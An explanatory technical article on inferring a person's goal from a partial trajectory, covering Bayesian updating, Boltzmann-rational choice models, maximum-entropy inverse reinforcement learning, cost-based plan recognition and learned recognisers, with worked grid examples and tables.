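# Inferring a person's goal from a partial trajectory: how confidence in the true goal grows as the trajectory unfolds

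## What does it mean to infer a goal from an unfinished trajectory?

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to reach or finish from what they have done so far. Researchers also call it goal recognition, plan recognition or intention recognition. The observer, who can be another person or a machine, usually assigns a probability to each possible goal and revises these probabilities as the person continues. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), Yin, Lu and Mou give self-driving cars, service robots and surveillance drones as examples of machines that face this task.

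Shen, Habibi and How (2018), in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, used 218 recorded walks at a junction on Ames Street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They marked by hand four places, P1 to P4, where a pedestrian might be heading. An autonomous car approaching the junction needs to know which of the four a pedestrian halfway across is heading for, preferably before the pedestrian gets there.

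The *trajectory* is the whole walk. Here it is a sequence of positions, but it could also be a sequence of actions, such as the steps in cooking a meal. The *prefix* is the part of the trajectory that the observer has seen so far. The *goal* is the end state the person is trying to reach on this occasion, such as being at a place, holding an object, or having finished a task. The *candidate goals*, P1 to P4, are the possible goals to which the observer assigns probabilities.

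Before the pedestrian moves, each candidate goal has a *prior*, its probability in the absence of any movement. *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (2015) notes that priors can come from context or from historical data, but not from the track under observation. Shen and colleagues know nothing about the walker in advance and treat all the goals as equally likely. Each goal also has a *likelihood*: the probability of the observed prefix if the person had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of the goal once the observer has taken the prefix into account. With g for a goal and x for the prefix:

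P(g | x) = P(x | g) · P(g) / Σ P(x | g′) · P(g′)

Each goal's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the candidate goals so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a walker's first few steps have a likelihood of 0.020 if the goal is P1, 0.010 if it is P2, and 0.005 if it is P3 or P4. These numbers are small because any exact path is one of very many, and only their relative sizes matter. With equal priors of 25%, the posteriors are 50% for P1, 25% for P2, and 12.5% each for P3 and P4. But if P2 is a busy bus stop, its prior might be 70%, with 10% for each of the others. The same steps then double the probability of P1 from 10% to 20%, but P2 is still the most probable goal at 70%.

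The posteriors add up to one whether or not the true goal is on the list. If the pedestrian is actually walking to a parked van, P1 to P4 will still share 100% between them. Shen and colleagues list a related limitation of their method. They picked the goals by hand and have no principled way to choose them.

The likelihood causes more trouble because it depends on a model of how people walk. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who has two possible goals. Earlier models gave every patch of the same kind of surface the same score, so the best route was made of straight lines that bent only where one surface met another. Real people walk in curves, however. The pedestrian is heading for Goal 1, but the early part of the curve happens to lie along the model's best route to Goal 2. With priors of 50% each, Bayes' rule then yields near-certainty in Goal 2, which is wrong even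 though the calculation is correct. This kind of mismatch between the observer's model of a person and how the person really behaves is called *misspecification*.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs to assume how someone with a given goal would act. The simplest assumption, that they always take the best available step, is too strict. If a person bound for P1 takes one step slightly off the best route, the likelihood of P1 drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

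The usual repair is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the person's current situation, a is an action, and Q is the value of that action for someone with goal g. For a walker, Q might be minus the length of the shortest route to g that begins with that step. The sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The *rationality parameter* β (beta) sets how strongly the person favours better actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that collect reward.

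A single choice shows what β does. A pedestrian heading for P1 stands at the kerb and can go left or right, and going left makes the walk one metre shorter. If β is 0, the pedestrian chooses at random and goes left half the time. The probability of going left rises to 52.5% when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5.

Now suppose P2 is the only other candidate, both are equally likely at first, and going right is the shorter way to P2, again by one metre. An observer who sees the pedestrian go left should raise P1 from 50% to 52.5%, 73% or 99.3%, depending on β. The observer's choice of β therefore determines how much each step changes their confidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe the trade-off in *Action understanding as inverse planning*: a high β closely fits people who follow the shortest path but fits erratic people very poorly, while a low β fits most behaviour,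 but only moderately well.

The size of β in the formula depends on the units of value. If the observer measures routes in centimetres instead of metres, β must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same person. The formula also uses only differences in value, so a saving of one metre has the same effect whether the routes are 10 and 11 metres long or 500 and 501. It isn't obvious that people choose routes this way.

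Pitis traces one argument for this formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that a person's relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. If we also require that only differences in value matter and that better options get higher probability, the exponential form is the only one possible with three or more options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same form differently. It assumes only that the person does well enough on average, then picks the most random pattern of choice that meets this condition, to avoid adding further assumptions.

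Economists also use the formula, but they interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economic version the person always picks the best action, and the choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. On this reading, a pedestrian who seems to step the wrong way may have noticed a puddle that the observer missed.

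Luce's condition is also the model's weakest assumption. Suppose a pedestrian can cross by a crosswalk or an equally good underpass. The formula gives each a probability of one half. If the underpass has two identical staircases and the observer counts them as separate actions, each of the three options gets one third, so the underpass's total probability rises to two thirds, although nothing about the person has changed. Pitis therefore defends the condition for independent actions but not for similar or redundant ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that accurately inferring people's preferences and values requires richer models of how people fall short of perfect choice.

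### Goals, next movements and rewards

Inferring a person's goal is easy to confuse with predicting their next movement or inferring their reward function. Shen and colleagues built a system that does all three, which makes the differences easy to see.

A *reward function* scores states or actions, and inferring one from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward function in the Ames Street system has one part that scores the ground, with road usually worth less than crosswalk, and another that rises as the walker nears the goal. Shen and colleagues fitted the ground scores, along with a penalty for sharp turns, to 186 of the recorded walks. The fitted values are meant to hold for pedestrians in general and at other junctions.

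Next, the system infers one person's goal on a single walk. It uses the first 2.5 seconds of the new trajectory to compute a probability for each candidate goal.

The system predicts movement only after it has assigned a probability to each goal. It draws a goal at random according to those probabilities, simulates a walk towards it, and repeats this 100 times to get a spread of possible paths for the next five seconds. Baker and colleagues do the same thing with a formula, which takes the probability of each future action under each goal and averages over the goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

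An observer can be good at predicting a person's next movement and bad at inferring their goal, or the reverse. If P1 and P2 both lie at the far end of the same pavement, the pedestrian's next step is nearly certain, but the two goals remain equally likely. If the goal is certain but there is a lamp post in the way, the observer may not know whether the person will pass it on the left or the right. For a car that only has to avoid a collision in the next second, predicting the movement matters more, but a robot that has to fetch something before the person reaches for it needs to infer the goal.

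Reward functions are harder to infer than either. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A pedestrian who uses the crosswalk every morning may dislike traffic, fear a fine or prefer the shady side of the street. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every walk equally good. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics, where it is called identification.

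Goal inference is a narrow case of learning what someone wants from what they do, and one where the answer can usually be checked. *Goal-driven Long-Term Trajectory Prediction* (2020) defines a pedestrian's goal as the last visible point of the trajectory, which usually lies at the edge of the walkable area. Under this definition, every complete recording includes the true goal, so a researcher can cut the recording short, infer the goal from what is left, and compare the result with where the person went. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the task formally with exactly one correct candidate goal, without giving the recogniser that information. An inferred reward function can't be checked by waiting for the walk to end, and knowing where someone went doesn't explain why they wanted to be there.

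The check is not perfect. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be wandering erratically towards a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. In the last two cases, the end of her trajectory reveals only the later goal. In camera footage, the last visible point may also be the edge of the picture rather than the person's destination. Still, for short trips to a known set of places, the goal is usually clear.

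Once the true goal is known, a researcher can evaluate the inference in several ways. The *confidence curve* plots the posterior of the true goal against the share of the trajectory observed. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the goal with the highest posterior is the true one. If an observer gives P1 40% and the others 20% each, and the pedestrian goes to P1, the observer's top guess is right but its confidence in the true goal is only 40%. *Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities an observer gives and how often those goals turn out to be true. Across many walks, the goals to which a well-calibrated observer gives 40% turn out to be true about 40% of the time.

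### Where the idea comes from

The oldest research tradition behind goal inference is plan recognition in artificial intelligence. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, treated it as the inverse of planning and approached it through logic. In one of his examples, the observer knows of four plans (hunting, hiking, robbing a bank and cashing a check) and learns that someone has fetched a gun. The observer can conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, and the observer assumes that a single plan explains both acts, the only remaining explanation is robbery. Logic alone cannot express that hunting trips are far more common than bank robberies, and Kautz granted that being able to express such differences was a major strength of the probabilistic approach. In the same year, Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A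 Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, used a network of probabilities to find the most probable plan. Early systems also needed a library of known plans to match against. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) credits Ramírez and Geffner with replacing the library, in 2009 and 2010, with a planning program and counting a goal as more likely if the observed actions fit a good plan for reaching it.

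Psychologists studying how people understand each other reached a similar idea. Baker and colleagues called it *inverse planning*, which means inferring a person's goal by finding the one that would make their actions a sensible plan. They tested it against people's judgements of figures moving through mazes, drawing on earlier work suggesting that infants expect others to take efficient routes to their goals. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning is usually traced to a short talk by Russell, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), two years before his paper with Ng. The LessWrong entry on the subject lists his motives, including that people and animals have no directly visible reward functions and that a machine might learn a skill by first learning what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In mobile computing, researchers wanted to predict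 where a driver was going. *Predestination* (Krumm and Horvitz, 2006) combined a driver's past destinations with driving behaviour to update the prediction during the trip, and left some probability for places the driver had never visited.

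## How is the probability of each goal computed as the person moves?

In a small example, a walker starts at (0,0) on a grid and can move up, down, left or right. The two candidate goals, A at (−2,4) and B at (2,4), each have a prior probability of 50%. The grid distance between two points is the fewest moves needed to get from one to the other, so both goals are six moves from the start.

Suppose the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the value of a move is the amount by which it reduces the grid distance to the goal. A move towards the goal has a value of +1 and a move away from it has a value of −1. For someone heading for A, up and left are good first moves, while down and right are bad ones. Each good move has a weight of exp(1) = 2.718 and each bad move has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368, so the four weights add up to 6.172. The walker therefore makes each good move with probability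 2.718/6.172 = 0.440 and each bad move with probability 0.368/6.172 = 0.060. For someone heading for B, up and right are the good first moves and down and left are the bad ones, with the same probabilities.

The walker goes up, up, left, left, up, up, and arrives at A.

| Move | New position | Probability of the move if the goal is A | Probability of the move if the goal is B | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
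| (start) | (0,0) | – | – | 0.50 |
| up | (0,1) | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.50 |
| up | (0,2) | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.50 |
| left | (−1,2) | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| left | (−2,2) | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.98 |
| up | (−2,3) | 0.711 | 0.440 | 0.99 |
| up | (−2,4) | 0.711 | 0.440 | 0.99 |

The first two moves are equally probable under both goals, so they leave the posterior at 0.50. The first left is different. Someone heading for A makes it with probability 0.440 and someone heading for B with probability 0.060, so Bayes' rule gives

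P(A | up, up, left) = (0.5 × 0.440) / (0.5 × 0.440 + 0.5 × 0.060) = 0.440 / 0.500 = 0.88

For the next move, 0.88 replaces the prior. After the second move left, the probability is (0.88 × 0.440) / (0.88 × 0.440 + 0.12 × 0.060), or 0.98. Multiplying all the step probabilities together at the end gives the same answer as updating after every move.

In the last two moves, going up brings the walker closer to both goals but slightly favours A. The walker is now directly below A, so up is the only good move for someone going there, while someone going to B could also have gone right.

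The prior matters most early on. Each move left multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.440/0.060, or about 7.4. If B had a prior of 90%, the posterior of A would have been 45% after the first move left and 86% after the second.

Multiplying step probabilities this way assumes that each move depends only on the goal and the walker's current position. It also requires the value of every move, from every position the walker might visit, for every candidate goal. Computing these values is easy on a small grid but laborious in a large world. Once the observer has them, each new step takes one multiplication per goal.

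Instead of calculating the likelihoods from single steps, researchers can use at least two other methods that assume rational behaviour. These methods give noticeably different posteriors on this same grid.

### Weighing whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to complete paths instead of single moves. Every path has a cost, which for a driver might combine distance, type of road and number of turns. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost:

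P(path | g) = exp(−cost(path)) / Z(start→g)

Z(start→g) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from the start to the goal, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. There is no separate β, because doubling all costs has the same effect as doubling β. The method is called "maximum entropy" because Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random distribution over paths that reproduces the average features of real routes, such as the number of left turns.

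An observer who has seen only a prefix needs the probability that a path begins with that prefix. To get it, we add up the probabilities of all the complete paths that do. Each of them costs as much as the prefix plus whatever the rest of the path costs. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prefix cost comes out as a common factor, and what remains is a sum over all the ways to finish the journey:

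P(prefix | g) = exp(−cost(prefix)) · Z(current point→g) / Z(start→g)

If moving costs the same whatever the goal, exp(−cost(prefix)) is the same number for A as for B. It then appears in every term of Bayes' rule, top and bottom, and cancels:

P(g | prefix) ∝ P(g) · Z(current point→g) / Z(start→g)

Only the start and the current point remain in the formula, so the route between them doesn't affect the posterior. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) uses the same formula, written as the exponential of the progress made towards each goal, for people wearing cameras. There, the current point includes the objects a person is holding as well as their location, so someone who has fetched a cup is in a different state from someone standing empty-handed in the same spot.

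The cost of the prefix cancels only if it is the same under every goal. Somebody rushing to catch a train may mind a detour far more than somebody strolling to the park. If so, the same prefix has a higher cost under one goal than the other, and that cost has to stay in the formula.

On the grid, let every move cost 2. With a cost of 1, Z would be infinite on an unbounded grid, because the number of possible paths grows almost fourfold with each extra move, faster than their weights shrink. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can fail to converge. After up, up, left, the posterior of A is 93%. It is the same after any other path that ends at (−1,2), whether that is left, up, up or a long, indirect route.

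Multiplying step probabilities with β = 2, which keeps the same penalty per move, gives 98% instead. The difference comes from the number of routes. There are three shortest routes from (−1,2) to A and ten to B, so the larger number of routes to B partly offsets their greater length.

Using step probabilities can also make the posterior depend oddly on the route. Suppose the walker in the table, now at (−2,2), steps up and then back down. The step method raises the posterior of A from 98.2% to 99.3%, the same increase as if they had gone on to A, even though they are back at (−2,2). A bad move is slightly more probable when only one of the four moves is good than when two are, so even the step away from A raises its posterior. Under the whole-path formula, the detour doesn't change the posterior.

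Ziebart and colleagues give a simpler case of the same problem. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another, but two of them share their first stretch before dividing. A model that assigns probabilities step by step gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the whole-path model gives each a third. The researchers tested both models using GPS records of about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. With the destination known, the whole-path model predicted routes slightly better. Its most likely path shared 78.8% of its distance with the real route, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step model.

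One example trip had five possible destinations. The driver was heading west, which made the three eastern destinations improbable. The posterior was divided between the two western ones mainly according to their priors, because the formula can't distinguish between destinations towards which the driver has made equal progress.

Adding up all the paths one at a time would be hopeless, but Z can be built backwards from the goal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, give the rule, which for a world without chance events amounts to

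Z(s→g) = Σ exp(−cost of the move) · Z(next point→g)

where the sum runs over the moves available at s, and Z at the goal itself is 1. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, who adjust the costs to make the true goal more probable rather than the observed path, put the running time of their version at the number of goals times the number of states, actions and time steps. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, and Ziebart and colleagues considered only a limited class of reasonably good paths when fitting their model to it.

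In continuous space, where a hand or a robot can follow infinitely many curves, the normalizing constant Z can be computed exactly only in special cases. *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains*, by Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues, estimates Z by sampling trajectories. A related method, sequential inverse plan search, simulates people who plan only part of the way ahead and samples their plans.

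### Comparing the cheapest plans

Many goals are tasks rather than places, such as making breakfast or loading a lorry. These tasks involve too many possible situations to list, let alone to give each one a value, but general-purpose planning programs can find an efficient sequence of actions for them. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner showed how to compute a likelihood from two runs of such a program.

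For each goal g, the planner looks for the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the right order, and for the cheapest plan that does not. Call their costs c(g, O) and c(g, not O). The difference between them is

Δ(g, O) = c(g, O) − c(g, not O)

and the likelihood is

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(g, O)))

The second formula follows from the Boltzmann assumption. Ramírez and Geffner make the probability of seeing O proportional to exp(−β · c(g, O)) and the probability of not seeing it proportional to exp(−β · c(g, not O)), and the two must add up to one. The likelihood is below one half when the observed actions are a detour on the way to g (Δ is positive), and above one half when avoiding them would have been the detour (Δ is negative).

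On the grid, after up, up, left, the shortest route to A that fits the observations takes six moves, and so does the shortest that doesn't, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For B, the shortest route that fits the observations takes eight moves and the shortest that doesn't takes six, so Δ is 2, which with β = 1 gives a likelihood of 0.119. The posterior of A is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.119) = 0.81, lower than the 0.88 computed from step probabilities. It rises to 0.97 after the second left and stays there because the last two moves don't lengthen the detour to B.

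Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula contains an approximation. Each goal has many plans, but the formula counts only the shortest of each kind. For example, three of the 15 shortest routes from the start to A begin with up, up, left. If the walker picked one of the 15 at random, the likelihood of that prefix would be 20%, but the formula gives 50%. The approximation is better when one plan is much shorter than the rest, which is rarely true on an open grid.

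The new method tolerates paths that aren't the best route to a goal. Their earlier method, from 2009, kept a goal only if the observations fitted a perfect plan for reaching it. Their example is an agent who wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, on a path that isn't the best route to any of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six. With the new method, three other goals are more probable than the true one at first, but the true goal stands out by the eleventh step.

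This method requires solving two planning problems for every goal. In one test, the observer had to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks, so each inference required solving 40 planning problems. With half of the actions visible, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took 1,423 seconds on average, and the true word was always among those rated most likely. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among the most likely only 54% of the time. In a kitchen with three possible meals, the fast planner needed 0.7 seconds and did as well as the slow one. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, consider the method ill-suited to live use, where the observer has to repeat the whole calculation whenever a new observation arrives.

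They had already found a cheaper way for the case where the goals are places. In 2017, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, replaced the awkward second term, the cheapest route that avoids the observations, with the cost of the cheapest route overall:

Δ₁(g, O) = c(start→g through O) − c(start→g)

The new second term doesn't depend on the observations, so the observer can compute it once at the start. The simpler formula nearly always gives the same answer as Ramírez and Geffner's. If at least one optimal route to the goal avoids the observations, the two formulas agree. They differ only when every optimal route runs through the observed points. For example, if a walker who can't move diagonally goes straight up towards a goal directly above, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives that goal a slightly higher probability than goals to the left and right. In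 Masters and Sardina's run, it gave 34.2% to the goal above and 32.9% to each of the others, while the simpler formula gave a third to each. This situation never came up in their randomly generated problems. On maps of connected rooms, Ramírez and Geffner's formula took from 4.5 to 14 times as long as the simpler one.

The original also failed in narrow mazes with a single route to the goal, where the cost of avoiding the observations is infinite. Masters and Sardina count this against it, but it seems to me more a programming problem than a flaw in the method, because the likelihood tends to 1 as Δ falls towards minus infinity.

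Their other simplification goes further:

Δ₂(g, n) = c(n→g) − c(start→g)

Here n is the point where the person was last seen. The formula omits the other observations because the distance already walked adds the same amount to every goal's Δ₁. Masters and Sardina prove that the goals stay in the same order. An airport security team could therefore work out in advance, for each entrance, which gate is the most likely destination of someone seen at any spot, without following anyone.

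Although Δ₂ ranks the goals in the same order, it can give them different probabilities. After up, up, left, Δ₂ is 3 − 6 = −3 for A and 5 − 6 = −1 for B. The likelihood formula then gives 0.953 and 0.731, so the posterior for A is 57%, compared with the original 81%. A is still the top guess, but an observer who waits for 80% confidence before acting would act on the original probability and not on this one. In Masters and Sardina's tests on room maps with imperfect routes, the probabilities from Δ₂ matched the original ones exactly in only 24% to 37% of problems, depending on how much of the route was visible.

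The problem comes from the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), because the effect of a given difference between two goals' Δ values depends on where those values fall on the curve. With a plain exponential, exp(−βΔ), a constant added to every goal's Δ would cancel, and both of Masters and Sardina's formulas would give 88%. The last formula would also approximate the whole-path method, since Z(current point→g)/Z(start→g) becomes exp(−βΔ₂) if we keep only the lowest-cost path in each sum Z.

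*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows another odd consequence of the S-curve, which is that walking in circles can make the leading goal more probable. One would expect aimless behaviour to make an observer less sure, or at least no surer. Suppose the walker at (−1,2) steps down and then up again. This adds two moves to the path to each goal, so it is no evidence for either. But Δ rises from 0 to 2 for A and from 2 to 4 for B, and Ramírez and Geffner's posterior for A rises from 81% to 87%. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, with β = 0.1, the leading goal's probability was 42% when the agent first reached a cell, 47% after one loop back to it, and 48% on the tenth visit.

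### Learning the likelihood from examples

All of these methods begin with a model of what a sensible person would do, but people also have habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes somebody whose grocery store is north-east of their home and whose workplace is south-east of it. They can walk to the store by going east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes take equally long, but they always start north because that way leads through a park. If they set off east one morning, a recogniser that considers only route length gives the store and the workplace about equal probability, although the person's habit makes the workplace more likely.

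GRAIL learns such habits from recorded examples. For each candidate goal, it uses recordings of agents pursuing that goal to train a separate *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training it. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the recorded action in each situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy until a second program can't tell its behaviour from the recordings. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is similar but also learns a reward function.

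When a new prefix arrives, GRAIL runs it past each policy and measures how far the policy's actions are from the observed ones:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ (action of the policy for g − observed action)²

The method sums over the T observed steps and picks the goal with the highest score. This stage is fast because it involves no planning.

The tests used simulated agents, and one set ran on a 9-by-9 grid called MiniGrid, with up to six goals and seven training examples per goal. The method was compared mainly with GRAQL, a recogniser that learns the value of each action by trial and error, separately for each goal, and assumes that people mostly choose high-value actions. Elhadad and colleagues report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often the recogniser is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's trajectories it identifies.

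The test modelled on the park had two goals. Several routes to each goal were equally short, but the agents always took the same one. Given 20% to 40% of the trajectory, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about as well as guessing. This shows that GRAIL can learn a habit, but the test was close to the easiest possible, because the habitual routes to the two goals start in different directions and GRAIL had trained on agents with exactly those habits.

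The results with six goals are more informative. In one condition the agents took the shortest path, and in the other they also made pointless turns on the spot before every action.

| Agents | Share of trajectory seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, behavioural cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
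| Pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAIL has a large advantage only when the agents behave oddly. When there were only two or four goals and the agents took the shortest paths, GRAQL scored higher than every version of GRAIL. Each score is an average over ten recognition tasks, and results varied a lot between tasks (GRAQL's average of 0.57 has a standard deviation of 0.26), so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

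The other set of tests used a simulated robot arm reaching for one of four targets, with only the first 2% of the movement visible. The comparison method here was DRACO, which also learns by trial and error but can handle continuous movement. Behavioural cloning did better than DRACO at every level of noise added to the arm's movements. For clean movements, Elhadad and colleagues write in their introduction that GRAIL matched DRACO or fell slightly short of it, but in their results section they write that all three versions of GRAIL beat it.

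Behavioural cloning was also the fastest to train on the grid, at about 5 seconds per goal, against 60 for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL. Training time grows in proportion to the number of goals, and each new goal needs new examples. Collecting those examples is probably the main obstacle outside a simulation. A car at a junction doesn't have seven recordings of the pedestrian in front of it walking to each place they might be going. If it used recordings of other pedestrians, it would learn what people usually do and miss the park-lover's habit.

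GRAIL's score is not a posterior either. It ranks the goals but doesn't measure how much more likely one is than another, and it can't easily be converted into a probability because it's an average over the observed steps. Ten moves that each fit A slightly better than B are much stronger evidence than one such move. Multiplying likelihoods reflects this, but the average error is the same in both cases. Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilities as future work. Such probabilities are still possible for a method that learns from examples. *WoRD* (2026) uses a diffusion model to learn from demonstrations how agents move, then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the candidate goals.

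## What decides how fast confidence in the true goal grows?

In the two-goal example, the first move to the left raised the posterior of A by 38 percentage points and the second raised it by 10. Both moves were equally strong evidence, and the second gain was smaller only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Odds don't have this problem. The odds of A against B are the posterior of A divided by the posterior of B. Both posteriors have the same denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels:

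P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] · Π P(aₜ | sₜ, A) / P(aₜ | sₜ, B)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t and sₜ is where they were when they took it. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio per step. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each step adds its log ratio to the total.

With natural logarithms and equal priors, the total for the example walk starts at 0. The first two moves up add nothing, each move left adds 2, and each of the last two moves up adds 0.48. The final total of 4.96 means odds of about 142 to 1. If there are several rivals, the observer keeps a total L(g′) for A against each rival g′, and the posterior of A is

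P(A | x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−L(g′)))

The rival with the lowest total holds A back the most.

### The expected gain from a step

How much will the next step add on average, if the goal really is A and the observer's model of the walker is right? To find out, we multiply each move's log ratio by its probability under A and add up the results:

D(A‖B) = Σ P(a | s, A) · log [P(a | s, A) / P(a | s, B)]

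On average, each action raises the log odds of the true goal against a rival by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the action probabilities under the two goals. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when each action has the same probability under both goals. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for an AI system that weighs rival theories of the world using independent observations. For a walker, the divergence also depends on the current position, so confidence grows faster at some points than at others.

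At the start of the example, the person goes left with probability 0.44, which adds 2 to the log-odds of A, and right with probability 0.06, which subtracts 2. Going up or down changes nothing, so the expected gain is 0.76 per step. At that rate, the probability of A takes about four steps to rise from 50% to 95%.

The walker in the example revealed their goal more slowly than average. A would gain about 1.5 on average over the first two moves, but this walker happened to go up twice, when they could have revealed their goal by going left.

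In other places, no move would help distinguish the goals. Suppose the walk starts at (−5,0), well to the left of both goals. Up and right are the good moves for both A and B until the walker reaches A's column or the row containing the goals. The divergence on that stretch is zero, so no move, including a mistake, changes the odds. *WoRD* gives a real example from recordings of vehicles at German roundabouts, where drivers bound for different exits follow the same arc and only the exit manoeuvre distinguishes them.

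### When a sensible step counts against the true goal

The next example adds a third candidate, C, at (0,4), directly above the start, and gives each goal a prior of one third. The walker takes the same path to A as before.

| Move | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Posterior of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| up | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| up | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| left | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
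| left | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| up | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| up | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A move is evidence for a goal when it is more probable under that goal than under the others, so a move that is sensible for a goal can still lower confidence in it. The first two moves, both up, are sensible for someone heading for A, but they lower A's posterior from 33% to 22%. Someone heading for C has only one good move, up, and makes it with probability 0.711, while someone heading for A has two good moves and goes up with probability 0.440. Only six of the 15 shortest routes to A begin with two moves up, but the single shortest route to C does.

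Ramírez and Geffner's formula also favours a goal straight ahead, and Masters and Sardina question whether it always should. They imagine a passenger on London's Circle Line who boarded at Edgware Road and has reached Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street lie ahead, in that order. The formula makes King's Cross the most probable destination, because going round the other way would have been a longer detour for King's Cross than for the other two. Masters and Sardina accept the principle but doubt that King's Cross is the most probable destination.

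The strength of this evidence should depend on how often people take the alternative route. On the open grid, someone bound for A is as likely to start left as up, so going up is informative. But hardly anyone bound for Liverpool Street goes the long way round, so taking the shorter way is very weak evidence for King's Cross.

### Why the true goal gains on average

The posterior of the true goal can fall, then, even if the observer's model is exactly right. But its expected value never does.

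Let p be the current posterior of the true goal g*. Let M(a) be the probability the observer gives to action a before seeing it, averaged over all the goals according to their posteriors. Bayes' rule makes the new posterior p′ = p · P(a | s, g*) / M(a). Someone with goal g* takes action a with probability P(a | s, g*), so the average of 1/p′ is

E[1/p′] = Σ P(a | s, g*) · M(a) / (p · P(a | s, g*)) = (1/p) · Σ M(a) = 1/p

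One over the posterior therefore stays the same on average, which makes it a *martingale*. Since the curve 1/x bends upwards, the average of 1/p′ is at least one over the average of p′, by Jensen's inequality. The average of 1/p′ equals 1/p, so 1/E[p′] is at most 1/p, and E[p′] is at least p.

The cancellation requires that someone with the true goal could take any of the actions, as a Boltzmann-rational person could. If they would never take some action that a person with a rival goal might take, one over the posterior falls on average, and the conclusion still holds. Bengio and colleagues prove this more general version.

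The first move in the three-goal example shows how the average can rise while the posterior usually falls:

| First move | Probability if the goal is A | Posterior of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| up | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| left | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| down | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| right | 0.06 | 0.10 |

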